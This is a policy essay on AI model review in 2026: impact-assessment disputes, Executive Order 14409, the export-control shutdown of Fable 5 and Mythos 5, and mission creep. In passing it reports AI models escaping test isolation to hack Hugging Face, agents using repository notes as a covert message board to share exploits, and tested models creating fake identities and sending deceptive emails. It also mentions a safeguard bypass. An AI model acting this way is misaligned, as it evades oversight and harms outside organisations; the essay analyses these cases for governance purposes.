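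Alder also knows very little about the school. It can test whether Heron gives dialect essays lower marks on average, but not whether a teacher will correct those marks. By contrast, working instructions for a nerve agent are dangerous almost anywhere. Testing a model before release works best for this kind of harm, which depends much more on what the model can do than on who has installed it.

### The dispute over impact assessments

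Dean Ball, an American writer on AI policy, discusses this difficulty in Hyperdimensional's *Impact Assessments are the Wrong Way to Regulate Frontier AI*. He criticizes Colorado's SB 205 and similar state bills, which would require developers and many businesses to write impact assessments and risk management plans before deploying AI. They would have to consider whether the AI could disadvantage people by race, sex, age, disability and so on, even unintentionally.

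Ball accepts that an assessment can make sense for a bank that trains a model to predict who will repay a loan. The bank's historical data may reflect past discrimination, the model does one job, and introducing it is already slow and expensive. The assessment adds little to that burden and might catch a real problem.

He then imagines a dentist who asks a general-purpose model to help with paperwork. Within a minute it has automated most of the paperwork and, without being asked, built a pricing model that could raise revenue by 11–14%. She must consider whether any of this could have "a material legal or similarly significant effect" on the cost of care for a protected group. It probably could, so she must write an assessment that describes the system's purpose and intended uses. But she doesn't yet know what it can do, and she can't use it in her practice to find out until she has written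 the assessment.

Ball expects businesses to respond by centralising decisions about AI in cautious committees and monitoring employees more closely. He thinks fewer businesses would then benefit from AI. He proposes exempting general-purpose models entirely and limiting the laws to intentional discrimination.

The argument about paperwork is strong, but the one about pricing is weaker because the dentist's pricing model, like the bank's, is a statistical model with a single purpose. She could assess it before she changes anyone's bill, without trying to predict everything else the general-purpose model might do. Limiting the laws to intentional discrimination would also exempt the bank in Ball's own example, which unintentionally copies old prejudices from its data.

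One reader replied to the essay that it is irresponsible for a dentist to let a system remake her business before she understands it. The reader conceded that impact assessments may be a bad remedy, but thought that requiring no checks at all was also bad.

This reply matters because a diffuse harm can be large without anyone noticing it. If pricing software adds $50 to the bills of 200,000 disabled patients, they lose $10 million in total, but none of them can see the pattern from a single bill. Ball points out that people can sue over unintentional discrimination whether or not these laws pass. But they have to discover it first, and someone with access to all the bills is much more likely to do so. Some institution should therefore look for such harms. A regulator that inspects prices would probably find more of them than a reviewer who tests the model before any dentist has used it.

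### Four hard cases

Suppose a political campaign uses Heron to hold private conversations with five million voters, adjusting its arguments to each voter's fears. The Code covers this most clearly. It requires developers who follow it to always assess harmful manipulation, which it defines to include "the strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" by targeting large populations. A reviewer would still have to separate distortion from ordinary campaigning, which also tries to change what people believe. SB 53 doesn't cover the campaign, because changing votes neither injures people nor destroys property. SB 53 might cover a fraud in which Heron, unsupervised, tricks people out of more than $1 billion, since its list of harms includes theft by false pretence, but a court would have to treat millions of conversations as a single incident.

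Now suppose thousands of fourteen-year-olds come to depend on Heron for company and withdraw from their friends. The Code's closest wording is "public mental health", one of its examples of what a developer should consider. Alder could reply that much weaker chatbots also create such attachments, so the risk isn't specific to high-impact capabilities. Nothing on SB 53's list covers this harm. OpenAI's 2025 framework doesn't include it in its tracked categories, although the company studies emotional well-being separately. These omissions are less worrying because the harm depends heavily on the product, including whether it checks users' ages and how strongly it is designed to keep them talking. A review of the bare model would miss most of that.

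The texts give more support for reviewing discriminatory output. Recital 110 mentions bias and discrimination, and the Code's examples include "non-discrimination". But discrimination isn't one of the four specified risks, and Alder could again argue that weaker models are just as biased. SB 53 excludes it in practice, as does OpenAI's list. Colorado's SB 205 covers it most directly, but its wording on material effects on consumers concerns decisions about things like loans and health care, so it probably wouldn't cover an insulting joke about an ethnic group.

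All of these texts cover models that act outside their developer's control. The Code defines loss of control to include people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", with no minimum number of victims. SB 53 includes a model evading the control of its developer or user, but only where this could lead to more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in losses. Its separate duty to report incidents is broader. Developers must report a loss of control that injures even one person. They must also report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and didn't happen in a test designed to provoke it.

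That last condition could matter a lot. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models escaped their isolation during cybersecurity evaluations in July 2026 and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Lawyers could argue over whether a test of hacking skill is also designed to provoke deception.

OpenAI had kept several of these dangers in its research categories because it thought its accounts of how they might cause severe harm were too undeveloped for full tracking. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cited the incident and early evidence that the company's upcoming model Astra might reach the Critical cyber threshold as reasons for "a broader approach". The company now requires stronger evidence throughout training that a model behaves as intended. Axios'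 *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework.

In the 2025 version of its framework, OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached a Critical threshold. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, and still linked to the 2025 version. By November, *Managing frontier AI risk* had set out different safeguards for research, internal use and public release. The models that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing, so a review just before release would have come too late to stop them.

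## Voluntary and mandatory review in the United States in 2026

While state legislatures were passing disclosure laws, the federal government set up its own review. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, invites developers to give the government early access to models that are unusually good at hacking. No law requires them to accept. But ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department made Anthropic, which develops Claude, cut off access to its two newest models. Critics have since argued that the review is voluntary in name only.

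### What section 3 of the order provides

Section 3 of *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to set up the review. The agencies must first build a classified benchmark for the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. They must also set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".

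The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, after consulting other security and White House officials. NIST, which houses CAISI, has a say in designing the benchmark, but the director doesn't have to consult it about a particular model. In *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer*, an essay for the legal site Lawfare, Tillipman (2026) calls this the wrong design because CAISI was already testing models under publicly announced agreements.

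The agencies share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate", so a company may never learn why its model qualified. As Tillipman points out, the order does not bar the director from designating a model whose developer never asked for it. The designation carries no penalty by itself, but a company that objects can't sue under the order because, under section 5(c), the order creates no enforceable rights.

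The steps in Section 3(b) are voluntary. A developer can ask whether a model under development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and can work with the government to choose those partners.

Suppose Alder wants to give Heron to forty banks and power companies on 1 May, so that they can find and fix security flaws in their systems, and to release it to the public in June. Under the order, Alder could give the government access from 1 April and agree on the list of forty with officials. The 30 days end when the forty get Heron. Many news reports, including KIOS's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026), wrongly described the 30 days as a period before public release, a mistake that Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* explains. The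 order sets no limit on how long the forty can have exclusive access, and Alder and the government could even agree never to release Heron to the public.

The order doesn't define a trusted partner either. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* points out that the order has no criteria for selecting one, though a place on the list could be worth a lot to a bank whose competitors aren't on it.

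Under the disclaimer in Section 3(c), nothing in "this section" authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This is narrower than a promise that the government will never block a release. Section 5 preserves the authority agencies already have by law, including the Commerce Department's control over exports.

### The draft that Trump did not sign

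Trump had planned to sign an earlier version on 21 May, with technology executives present. According to Tillipman, the White House cancelled the ceremony hours beforehand, reportedly after phone calls from David Sacks and other technology leaders. Trump said at the time that he worried the order would cause American companies to lose their lead over China.

The draft order would have given the government up to 90 days with a model. Some industry officials wanted as little as 14, according to Engadget's *Trump signs scaled-back AI cybersecurity order*, and the final order allows 30. A month is probably enough to run existing tests, since GPT-6.2 Astra later finished the British institute's hardest exercise in about five hours. It is much less likely to be enough to fix the flaws those tests find, especially in old software used by many hospitals.

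Commentators disagree about whether the disclaimer was also a concession. Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) describes it as added after the May draft, while Tillipman writes that Trump signed with the disclaimer "intact", which implies that it was already in the draft. The review was voluntary in both versions.

### How Fable 5 and Mythos 5 went offline

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards and was meant for the general public. Mythos has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few organisations that use it to defend computer systems.

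Officials already distrusted Anthropic. The Spokesman-Review's *How Anthropic lost the White House's trust*, a Washington Post story, reported that the administration had approved Anthropic's list of 111 organisations due to receive Mythos. Anthropic later disclosed that about 50 more already had access. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. The administration then began to consider export controls, weeks before it used them. A person close to Anthropic denied that the company had withheld any partner's name, and said the government first threatened export controls on 12 June.

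On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, warned officials about a way around Fable's safeguards. Jassy, whose company is a major investor in Anthropic, was answering the administration's request for feedback, according to Hindustan Times' *90-min ultimatum, tense calls, wellness retreat*, which relays reporting by Politico. The White House spent much of the next day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily. In three calls, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that officials had misunderstood the problem.

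The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 that afternoon. It ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign staff, from using either model inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut both models off for everyone.

The two sides gave very different accounts of the danger, both described in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026). Sacks wrote that the technique could make a cyber weapon operable, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the technique had exposed only a handful of minor vulnerabilities. In one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, but Anthropic found that every other model it tested could do the same, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. If that is right, taking Fable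 away barely hindered attackers. These were the company's own tests, though, and the government published no evidence to rebut them. On 12 June, Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that officials had given it only verbal evidence.

Some officials seem to have objected as much to Anthropic's conduct as to the flaw. One blamed the controls on the company's "recklessness" in responding to officials' concerns (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Another complained to the Post that the administration had asked for Anthropic's technical experts on Friday morning, but they didn't reach Washington until Sunday night. Anthropic said its senior technical staff had met officials online throughout the weekend.

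On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, but Fortune (2026) reported that the letter didn't mention any change for Fable. The government lifted all the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned on 1 July after nearly three weeks offline. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupted more harmless programming work. Anthropic also promised to expand the government's early access to future models and their safeguards.

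Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026). That standard is much vaguer than whether a model can break into computers. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, the government had forced a model off the market over safeguards that its own testers rated highly.

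### The legal authority for the restrictions

Commerce based the restrictions on the export regulations, not on the order. It used an "is informed" letter, which confidentially notifies a single company that it needs a licence to export something and takes effect immediately. Rozenshtein, a law professor, wrote that this was the first time the government had used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

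Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the letter, which Bloomberg published on 16 June. Commerce cited a rule about military-intelligence uses in certain countries, such as Russia and China, but applied the restriction to all foreigners. It also cited a provision of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

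The harder problem for Commerce is whether using a model counts as an export. Under the regulations, an American company that releases controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States has exported it to that person's home country. But someone who chats with Fable gets answers and never sees the model's weights, the billions of numbers that make it work. Commerce said in 2016 that potential access to a technology isn't a release, and it has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations.

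The government could reply that a foreign laboratory can copy much of a model's skill by asking it enough questions (the distillation described earlier). The Harvard essay finds this unpersuasive because the regulations don't treat sharing a program's machine code with a foreigner as an export, even though a patient engineer can reconstruct the source code from it. Rozenshtein offers the government a better argument. The regulations define technology to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and some of a model's answers might qualify, such as instructions for building a cyberattack tool. That would justify controlling those answers, but it would justify denying a student in Lyon help with her essay only if Anthropic's filters couldn't block the dangerous ones.

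The House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members doubted existing law covered it. The company Legion Legaltech sued over the directive on 23 June, and the government lifted the controls a week later. The directive's legal basis looks weak for ordinary users, especially for those inside the United States, but Anthropic's customers still lost the models within hours.

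### The limited release of GPT-5.6

On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, though it had planned to open the model to everyone that day. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who wrote that the limited launch was "at the request of the US government", and that this was bad news. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reported that the government had vetted the partners. OpenAI said, more mildly, that it had "shared" their participation with the government.

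Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had cleared OpenAI for a broad launch. The public therefore waited at least twelve days longer than OpenAI had intended.

This episode drew less attention than the Fable one but is better evidence of licensing. Anthropic released Fable without waiting for permission and then lost it. OpenAI withheld a finished model from the public until the government was satisfied, apparently without a legal order requiring it to. The arrangement also closely resembled the trusted-partner stage in section 3(b), which the agencies were not due to finish designing for another five weeks.

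### The framework that nobody outside can read

The White House said it had met the order's 1 August deadline. But it wouldn't disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). An official told CBS News only that the White House would discuss the framework with industry partners (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). CBS News reported in September that the framework was still unpublished (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026).

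The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders couldn't tell which models it covers or whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Such a restriction could matter a great deal to Britain, whose institute also tests American models before release.

Very little is public about how the framework treats open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, Stan (2026) reported that open-model developers were largely left out of the preview that big companies received, and that a coalition of groups from the left and right wanted the text published. Tech Policy Press argues that any trigger should depend partly on how a developer releases a model, including whether it publishes the weights.

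This kind of review works badly for open models. If Alder runs Heron on its own servers, the government can ask for a pause after launch, as it did with Fable. Once Alder has published Heron's weights, the government can't recall them. Export law may also be less useful, because it exempts software that has already spread widely. So only review before release can prevent harm from an open model, and a government that took this seriously would have a much stronger reason to want a veto.

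### The September accord and the December deadlines

The September White House Accord on Super Intelligence covers companies' internal controls and outside audits. The administration's new AI task force went further in October. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reported that it told companies to report and immediately fix any "rogue" behaviour by their models, after a State Department spokesman said that an Anthropic model in testing had submitted visa applications. The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, starting a 120-day window that ends in mid-February 2027. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported that it would commission a study of cybersecurity, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". These topics cover a wider range of harms than the order's benchmark does. NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's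 Risks* reported that the task force also planned a system for laboratories to warn the government about breaches and jailbreaks, but didn't discuss new laws or rules.

On 3 December officials and the companies set dates for carrying out the accord, which Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), quoting Semafor, calls "nonbinding". Besides hiring auditors, the companies agreed to form internal teams by 31 December to monitor model safety. By the same day they will announce a process for keeping their models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways, according to CNA. They will have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. None of these milestones makes a model's release depend on a test result or an official's consent, so the accord adds little to the case that the United States has a licensing system.

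### What a developer loses by declining

The voluntary review amounts to de facto licensing only if refusing it would cause a developer a loss too serious to accept. The most likely losses are government contracts, permission to export, and the goodwill of officials.

Tillipman argues that government contracts could turn a voluntary review into a requirement. The main developers already sell to the government and want to sell more. An agency could give a better rating to a supplier whose model had gone through the review, and could later refuse to consider anyone else. The same thing happened with FedRAMP, a security check for cloud services, which began as guidance to agencies, soon became a practical requirement for selling to them, and ended up in a statute. The pressure can also reach a developer with no federal contracts, because a contractor that builds on its model may have to pass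 the government's terms down to it.

Developers also know that a dispute with the government can harm their business. Earlier in 2026, after a contract dispute, the government designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and ordered every agency to stop using its technology. A court had temporarily blocked both measures by late June. NSPM-11, a presidential memorandum issued that month, directs defence and intelligence agencies to end contracts, where the law allows, with companies that show a pattern of conduct inconsistent with its AI policies.

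However, none of this was a penalty for skipping model review. Tillipman wrote before the framework existed and gives no example of a contract that requires it, so her argument is a forecast, though a fairly convincing one.

The critics have their best evidence on export permission, since Anthropic lost every customer for two flagship products overnight. But export controls apply only to foreign nationals, and green-card holders don't count as foreign for this purpose. If Alder checked its users' passports, it could keep selling Heron to Americans after a letter like the one Anthropic received. It would still lose its foreign customers and the help of its foreign engineers. A court might also decide that chatting with a model isn't an export. Until one does, any developer planning a launch has to allow for such a letter.

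Goodwill is much harder to measure. A developer on good terms with officials may get more say over who its trusted partners are, and perhaps an informal call before a formal letter. Just Security's essay on the chokepoint state reports that the law firm A&O Shearman has advised companies to engage "proactively" with agencies to be well placed for trusted-partner status. That advice suggests that companies don't feel free to ignore the programme.

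### Whether any developer has declined

No developer has publicly refused a review under the August framework. This is weaker evidence of de facto licensing than it seems, because the framework is secret. Every developer may have agreed to everything, or one may have refused, released its model anyway and heard nothing more about it, which would be strong evidence against de facto licensing.

Anthropic came closest to refusing review. It refused a request to withdraw Fable, but it didn't refuse testing. By its own account, it had worked with the American and British governments and with private testers to attack the model's safeguards in the weeks before launch. A White House official told the Post that Anthropic hadn't complied with the order's voluntary testing regime, but the newspaper noted that the regime wasn't yet fully in effect.

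The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, concludes that companies that don't submit to the tests will probably face retaliation. The Fable episode suggests that even a company that goes through government testing can lose its model three days after launch, which is more worrying for developers.

The claim of de facto licensing is well supported for June and early July of 2026. In those weeks the government decided when the public could use the newest models from two of the leading American developers. The claim is unproven for the months since. Two episodes under improvised arrangements don't establish a permanent system, and during the first a White House official said the administration had no intention of acting against other companies' products. But OpenAI's limited launch came less than two weeks later, so the statement may not have reassured developers much.

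### What the critics want instead

The critics disagree about what is wrong. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, is mostly worried about abuse by the president. Its article gives the hypothetical example of officials secretly naming the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leaving out the Democrats. The Center concedes that the action against Anthropic's models may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done the same. It wants Congress to give the executive a temporary power to restrict a model, subject to disclosure and review by the courts. Adam Conner wrote both this article and the October list of open questions in Lawfare, so the two pieces represent one person's view.

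Cato dislikes formal licensing too, but considers the present arrangement worse. A drug company that the Food and Drug Administration rejects at least knows which agency decided, under what statute and how to appeal, whereas Anthropic had to negotiate in private over an unwritten standard.

Just Security's essay on the chokepoint state gives a different reason why nobody refuses: the leading firms gain from taking part. They help design the rules and choose the trusted partners, while smaller competitors struggle to catch up. If this is right, counting refusals tells us very little, because companies won't refuse something that benefits them. The explanation fits reports that big companies previewed the framework, but it fits the events of June less well, since Anthropic is as much an insider as any developer and still lost its best product.

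The other Just Security article argues that the review isn't mandatory enough, because a voluntary scheme can't bind a developer that is reckless or changes its mind about cooperating. It argues that binding rules should start with hacking, because a tester can see whether a model exploited a vulnerability. This is true of a single vulnerability, but the Fable dispute suggests that such evidence doesn't settle much. Both sides had seen the same kind of demonstration but disagreed about whether it showed enough danger to justify withdrawing the model.

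### The case for the government

The disclaimer in section 3(c) matters more than its critics admit. An official who claimed that the order gave him a veto would be contradicting its text, and the developer's lawyers would cite that text in response. The power he could use comes from a law Congress passed in 2018, so Commerce would have had it even if Trump had never signed the order. Commerce acted on a specific report from Amazon, which wanted Anthropic to succeed, and lifted the controls after Anthropic fixed the reported flaw. A defender of the government could reasonably call this a product recall that lasted less than three weeks and had no connection to the voluntary review.

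A weakness of recalls is that they need a standard. If weaker models could do everything Fable did in Amazon's report, a consistent regulator would have recalled them too or left Fable available.

The developers welcomed the order. Altman wrote that it "gets the balance right", and Anthropic called it an important step. They may have had strategic reasons to praise it, since the government is a large customer and accepting a voluntary system helps them argue against a compulsory one. But Anthropic has also asked for more government power. Days before the Commerce letter, Amodei argued in an essay that the government should be able to block a model that outside testing finds unacceptably risky. Anthropic repeated this on the night it lost Fable, and objected that the directive had not followed a transparent or fair statutory process. An OpenAI executive has also told Politico that the company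 will push for mandatory evaluations.

There is a strong security case for early access, because a model that can find flaws in a hospital's software is as useful to a blackmailer as to the hospital, and the hospital needs to use it first. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that a review window may help agencies detect vulnerabilities and possible abuses earlier. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Engadget that an opaque process could let an administration block models for political reasons, but he also saw "a lot of sense" in letting infrastructure operators patch their systems first. The review also creates a security risk, because a government store of sensitive details about the most capable models would be a valuable target for foreign spies.

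Some secrecy is also justified. If the NSA published its test questions and scoring, developers could train their models to pass, and attackers would get a list of methods that work. Tillipman accepts this, but sees no reason to hide the standard or the process for challenging a designation. Publishing who counts as a trusted partner, how long the partner stage can last and whether open models are covered would not help anyone carry out a cyberattack.

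## When wider review counts as mission creep

People tend to call an expansion of review "mission creep" when they dislike it, whether or not the expansion makes sense. The term is more useful if it refers only to an expansion that the review's original purpose does not justify and that no accountable body openly decided on.

Wider review counts as mission creep only if the addition falls outside the review's purpose and was made without public approval. If Congress voted to make the NSA check chatbots for bad grammar, the law would be silly, but it wouldn't be mission creep, because voters would know who had passed it and Congress could repeal it. If the agency's staff quietly added a test for a new type of cyberattack, they would have skipped public approval, but the test would still serve the review's purpose. Mission creep is hard to reverse because nobody argued for the addition in public,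 so nobody has to defend it.

### Ronald White on creep and drift

The philosopher Ronald White argued that IRBs, designed to protect the subjects of federally funded research from physical harm, had taken on "unrelated mandates" that kept them from doing this properly. He called this mission creep, which he considered more deliberate and underhanded than mission drift. In mission drift, people gradually expand a process that works reasonably well, without much thought, until it can no longer do its original job.

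This is a good starting point because it ties the complaint to a particular original job. But telling creep from drift requires knowing what people intended, and officials rarely record an intent to deceive. *Mission creep*, an article about a University of Illinois white paper on IRBs, describes a milder case. Many of the people who wrote the white paper had served on the university's own board. They said they weren't attacking IRBs and wanted to relieve them of some of their work, so one can evidently believe a board does too much without suspecting its members of bad faith.

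White's account also makes it hard to spot drift early or object to the first few additions, because a process has drifted only once it can no longer do its job. Whether it has drifted also depends on which mandates one counts as unrelated. Privacy is unrelated if IRBs exist to prevent physical harm, but not if they exist to protect people.

### Growth that isn't mission creep

Suppose reviewers test Heron for its skill at breaking into office networks, then learn that a rival's model can break into the control systems of water plants. They would have a duty to test Heron on water plants too, because this is a new danger of the same kind.

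More models can also fall under review without anyone changing the rules, as has happened with the EU's fixed compute threshold. Legislators openly chose that threshold, so this growth is closer to neglect than to creep. The remedy is to update the threshold. Forbidding officials to expand the review wouldn't help, because they haven't expanded it.

Added procedure is harder to classify. If the review of Heron takes ten weeks instead of two but covers the same harms, the extra eight weeks may be necessary, because better models take longer to test, or they may be wasted. Either way, the reviewers are still looking for the harms they were supposed to find. The extra steps become mission creep if they serve some other purpose, such as giving the reviewers a signed form to protect them from blame if something goes wrong.

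An official could also hold up Heron because Alder's chief executive had criticised the president, or because a competitor had asked him to. He wouldn't need to widen the review, since he could cite an ordinary hacking result that he would have ignored in another company's model. This is abuse of the review, and it can be much worse than mission creep. A narrow remit only partly prevents it, by giving him fewer results to choose from.

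### Four questions about an expansion

To judge a proposed addition to a review, one can ask:

- Does it serve the review's stated purpose?
- Is there evidence of the harm?
- Can this reviewer assess it?
- Did an accountable body openly decide to add it?

The original purpose of a review justifies expanding it only if examining the new matter serves that purpose, the harm is real, and the reviewer is competent to look for that harm. If any of these conditions is not met and nobody accountable openly decided to expand the review, the expansion is mission creep. If a legislature openly adopts the expansion anyway, the review has a new mission, which may be good or bad.

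An accountable body could be a legislature, a president who signs a public order, or an agency that uses its legal powers to make a rule in public. The director of the NSA wouldn't qualify when revising a classified benchmark, even if the revision were sensible. The evidence needed also depends on the demand, since asking Alder a question requires much less evidence than keeping Heron off the market.

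Whether a wider review exceeds its purpose depends on how broadly that purpose is stated. Section 3 of Executive Order 14409, as published in the Federal Register, sets up a benchmark for "advanced cyber capabilities". The Congressional Research Service summarises the goals of the whole order as accelerating AI innovation and improving security. The narrower wording is the better standard because it describes the reviewers' task. Almost any test improves somebody's security, so the broader wording would rule out very little.

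### Adding biological risk to a cyber review

Helping someone grow a pathogen is not a cyber capability, so the order's stated purpose doesn't cover it. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that it had shut down several potential efforts by scientists to use Claude for research that might have led to biological weapons, according to CBS News. This suggests that people may seek such help, but it is the company's own account and doesn't show how much Claude would have helped them.

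The government as a whole could assess the risk. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* argues that federal agencies have classified intelligence and expertise in biological and chemical defence that no company can replicate. But the order puts the NSA in charge, whose expertise is in codes and computers. CAISI would be a better choice because it has tested models for biological risk since 2024, with help from health officials.

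Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, asked the administration in May to vet models for cyberattacks and weapons development, according to CNA's *AI labs should pass safety review to get US government contracts*. Three weeks later President Trump signed an order whose benchmark covered only cyber capabilities. If he amended the order to cover weapons development, or Congress passed a law to do so, the review would openly gain a second purpose, and probably a good one. If NSA staff added biology questions to the classified benchmark on their own, that would be mission creep, even though the danger is real.

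### Reviewing models before internal use

The case for starting review earlier is much stronger. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 while they were still in testing. A cyber review exists to prevent cyberattacks, and an attack can do as much harm before a model's release as after it.

According to Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, OpenAI's researchers later traced the incident to early May, when agents struggling with security tasks began leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository. Over time, the agents came to use the notes as a kind of message board to share partial exploits and divide up the work. Someone reviewing how OpenAI used its models internally would have had about two months to notice. Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed that their models broke into other companies' systems during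 testing.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a blueprint for a federal law, would define "deployment" to include a developer's own use of a model. In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and more than a dozen other groups cited the summer's incidents and asked for more examination of models before both internal and external deployment. According to Exame's *Proposta da Anthropic para regular IA vira alvo de críticas* (2026), Anthropic has circulated a draft bill that would let a court suspend a model's development or internal use as well as its release.

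It is less clear that reviewers could do this well. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026) considers evaluations of internal models more practical than a ban on self-improving AI, but asks who would set the criteria and who would decide that a model is safe enough. A model in training also keeps changing. If Alder saved a new version of Heron every week and each review took 30 days, Alder would have four newer versions by the time reviewers finished the first.

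A single check in April, before Alder's engineers start using Heron, would be more manageable. But a one-time check might have missed the trouble at OpenAI, where the agents' behaviour developed over weeks. To catch problems like that, reviewers would have to keep watching, which requires people inside the company or regular access to its logs.

The tests can also do harm. In a government test in July, the British institute gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol internet access and turned off key safeguards. By the institute's count, the models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, including creating fake identities and sending deceptive emails. Earlier review would mean more such tests on less finished models, so it should probably begin by checking whether the testers can contain the model.

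These are design problems, and they don't make internal use a separate subject from cyberattacks. If Congress or the president openly extended review to internal use, the extension would be justified because there have been real victims. The government seems to be going the other way. Nolan reports that officials told companies to submit models as close to launch-ready as possible.

### Disclosing how AI helps to build AI

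In October, ARI proposed that developers disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). Under the group's August blueprint for such a rule, each developer would file a confidential report every quarter, and another within four business days of discovering a material change. The reports would include the share of computing devoted to autonomous work and the share of the AI's output that a human examined.

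Suppose Alder's staff can check 100 pieces of AI-written research a month. If Alder's models produce 1,000 pieces a month, the staff can check 10% of them, but if output later grows to 50,000, they can check only 0.2%. A tester who examined Heron just before its release would learn nothing about how much of this research the staff check.

The disclosures don't measure hacking skill, so they serve the order's purpose only indirectly. The better reason to review automated research is ARI's argument that it reduces human oversight as it grows. ARI also argues that automated research could speed up every other danger until the safety standards can't keep pace. This is plausible, but speeding up AI development isn't enough to justify review, since cheap electricity does the same and that wouldn't justify inspecting Alder's power contracts.

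The evidence on automated AI research is unsettled. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) describes AI systems as increasingly integral to research at the leading companies, which some observers take as a sign that full automation is coming. In July more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies called for the government to build the capacity to "pace" automated research, according to the Institute for Progress, a think tank. ARI says the filings would help to show whether automation leads to runaway acceleration or stalls. That is a fair reason to ask companies for information, but not enough to justify a ban.

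Reviewers would also need to define recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve the process that produces their successors. Lorica asks whether using a coding agent to improve a training pipeline counts. ARI partly avoids this problem by relying on quantities that an auditor can check, though someone would still have to decide which work was autonomous.

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a Politico report that Representative Lori Trahan was reworking the FRONTIER Act, a bill on federal oversight of frontier AI, to add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement. Her Republican co-author hadn't agreed to the changes. If the bill passes with them, Congress will have publicly chosen a new mission, which isn't mission creep even if the mission turns out to be a mistake.

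### Choosing who gets a model early

The order lets the government help choose the "trusted partners" that get a model before everyone else. The aim, according to eWeek's *Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking to Vet Powerful AI Models*, is to "promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure". This power is not mission creep, because it serves the purpose of the review and the president signed a public order that includes it.

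Individual decisions about who gets early access are harder to assess. Suppose two similar power companies want Heron and only one gets it in May. Officials could defend either choice as protecting infrastructure, and "secure innovation" is vague enough to cover a favour to a software firm. The agencies know a lot about which networks are vulnerable, but have no special skill in judging how a month's head start affects competition between banks.

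In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) accepts that security review before release is reasonable in principle. She distinguishes a governance process, which has published thresholds and fixed timelines, from discretion, which rests on relationships and often on politics. The choice of partners is currently discretionary, and the selection criteria are secret, so outsiders can't tell whether officials are defending networks or rewarding friends.

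### Adding political bias

A draft bill from Senator Marsha Blackburn in March 2026 included independent audits of AI systems for bias, including bias over political views, according to ITC.ua's *В США готовят жесткий закон об ИИ*. Such audits would make no sense as part of the order's review, because Heron's answers about tax cuts have no bearing on whether it can break into a bank. Testers could measure whether Heron treats two parties differently, but people disagree about what a neutral answer is, and a security agency that answers to the president is badly placed to settle that disagreement.

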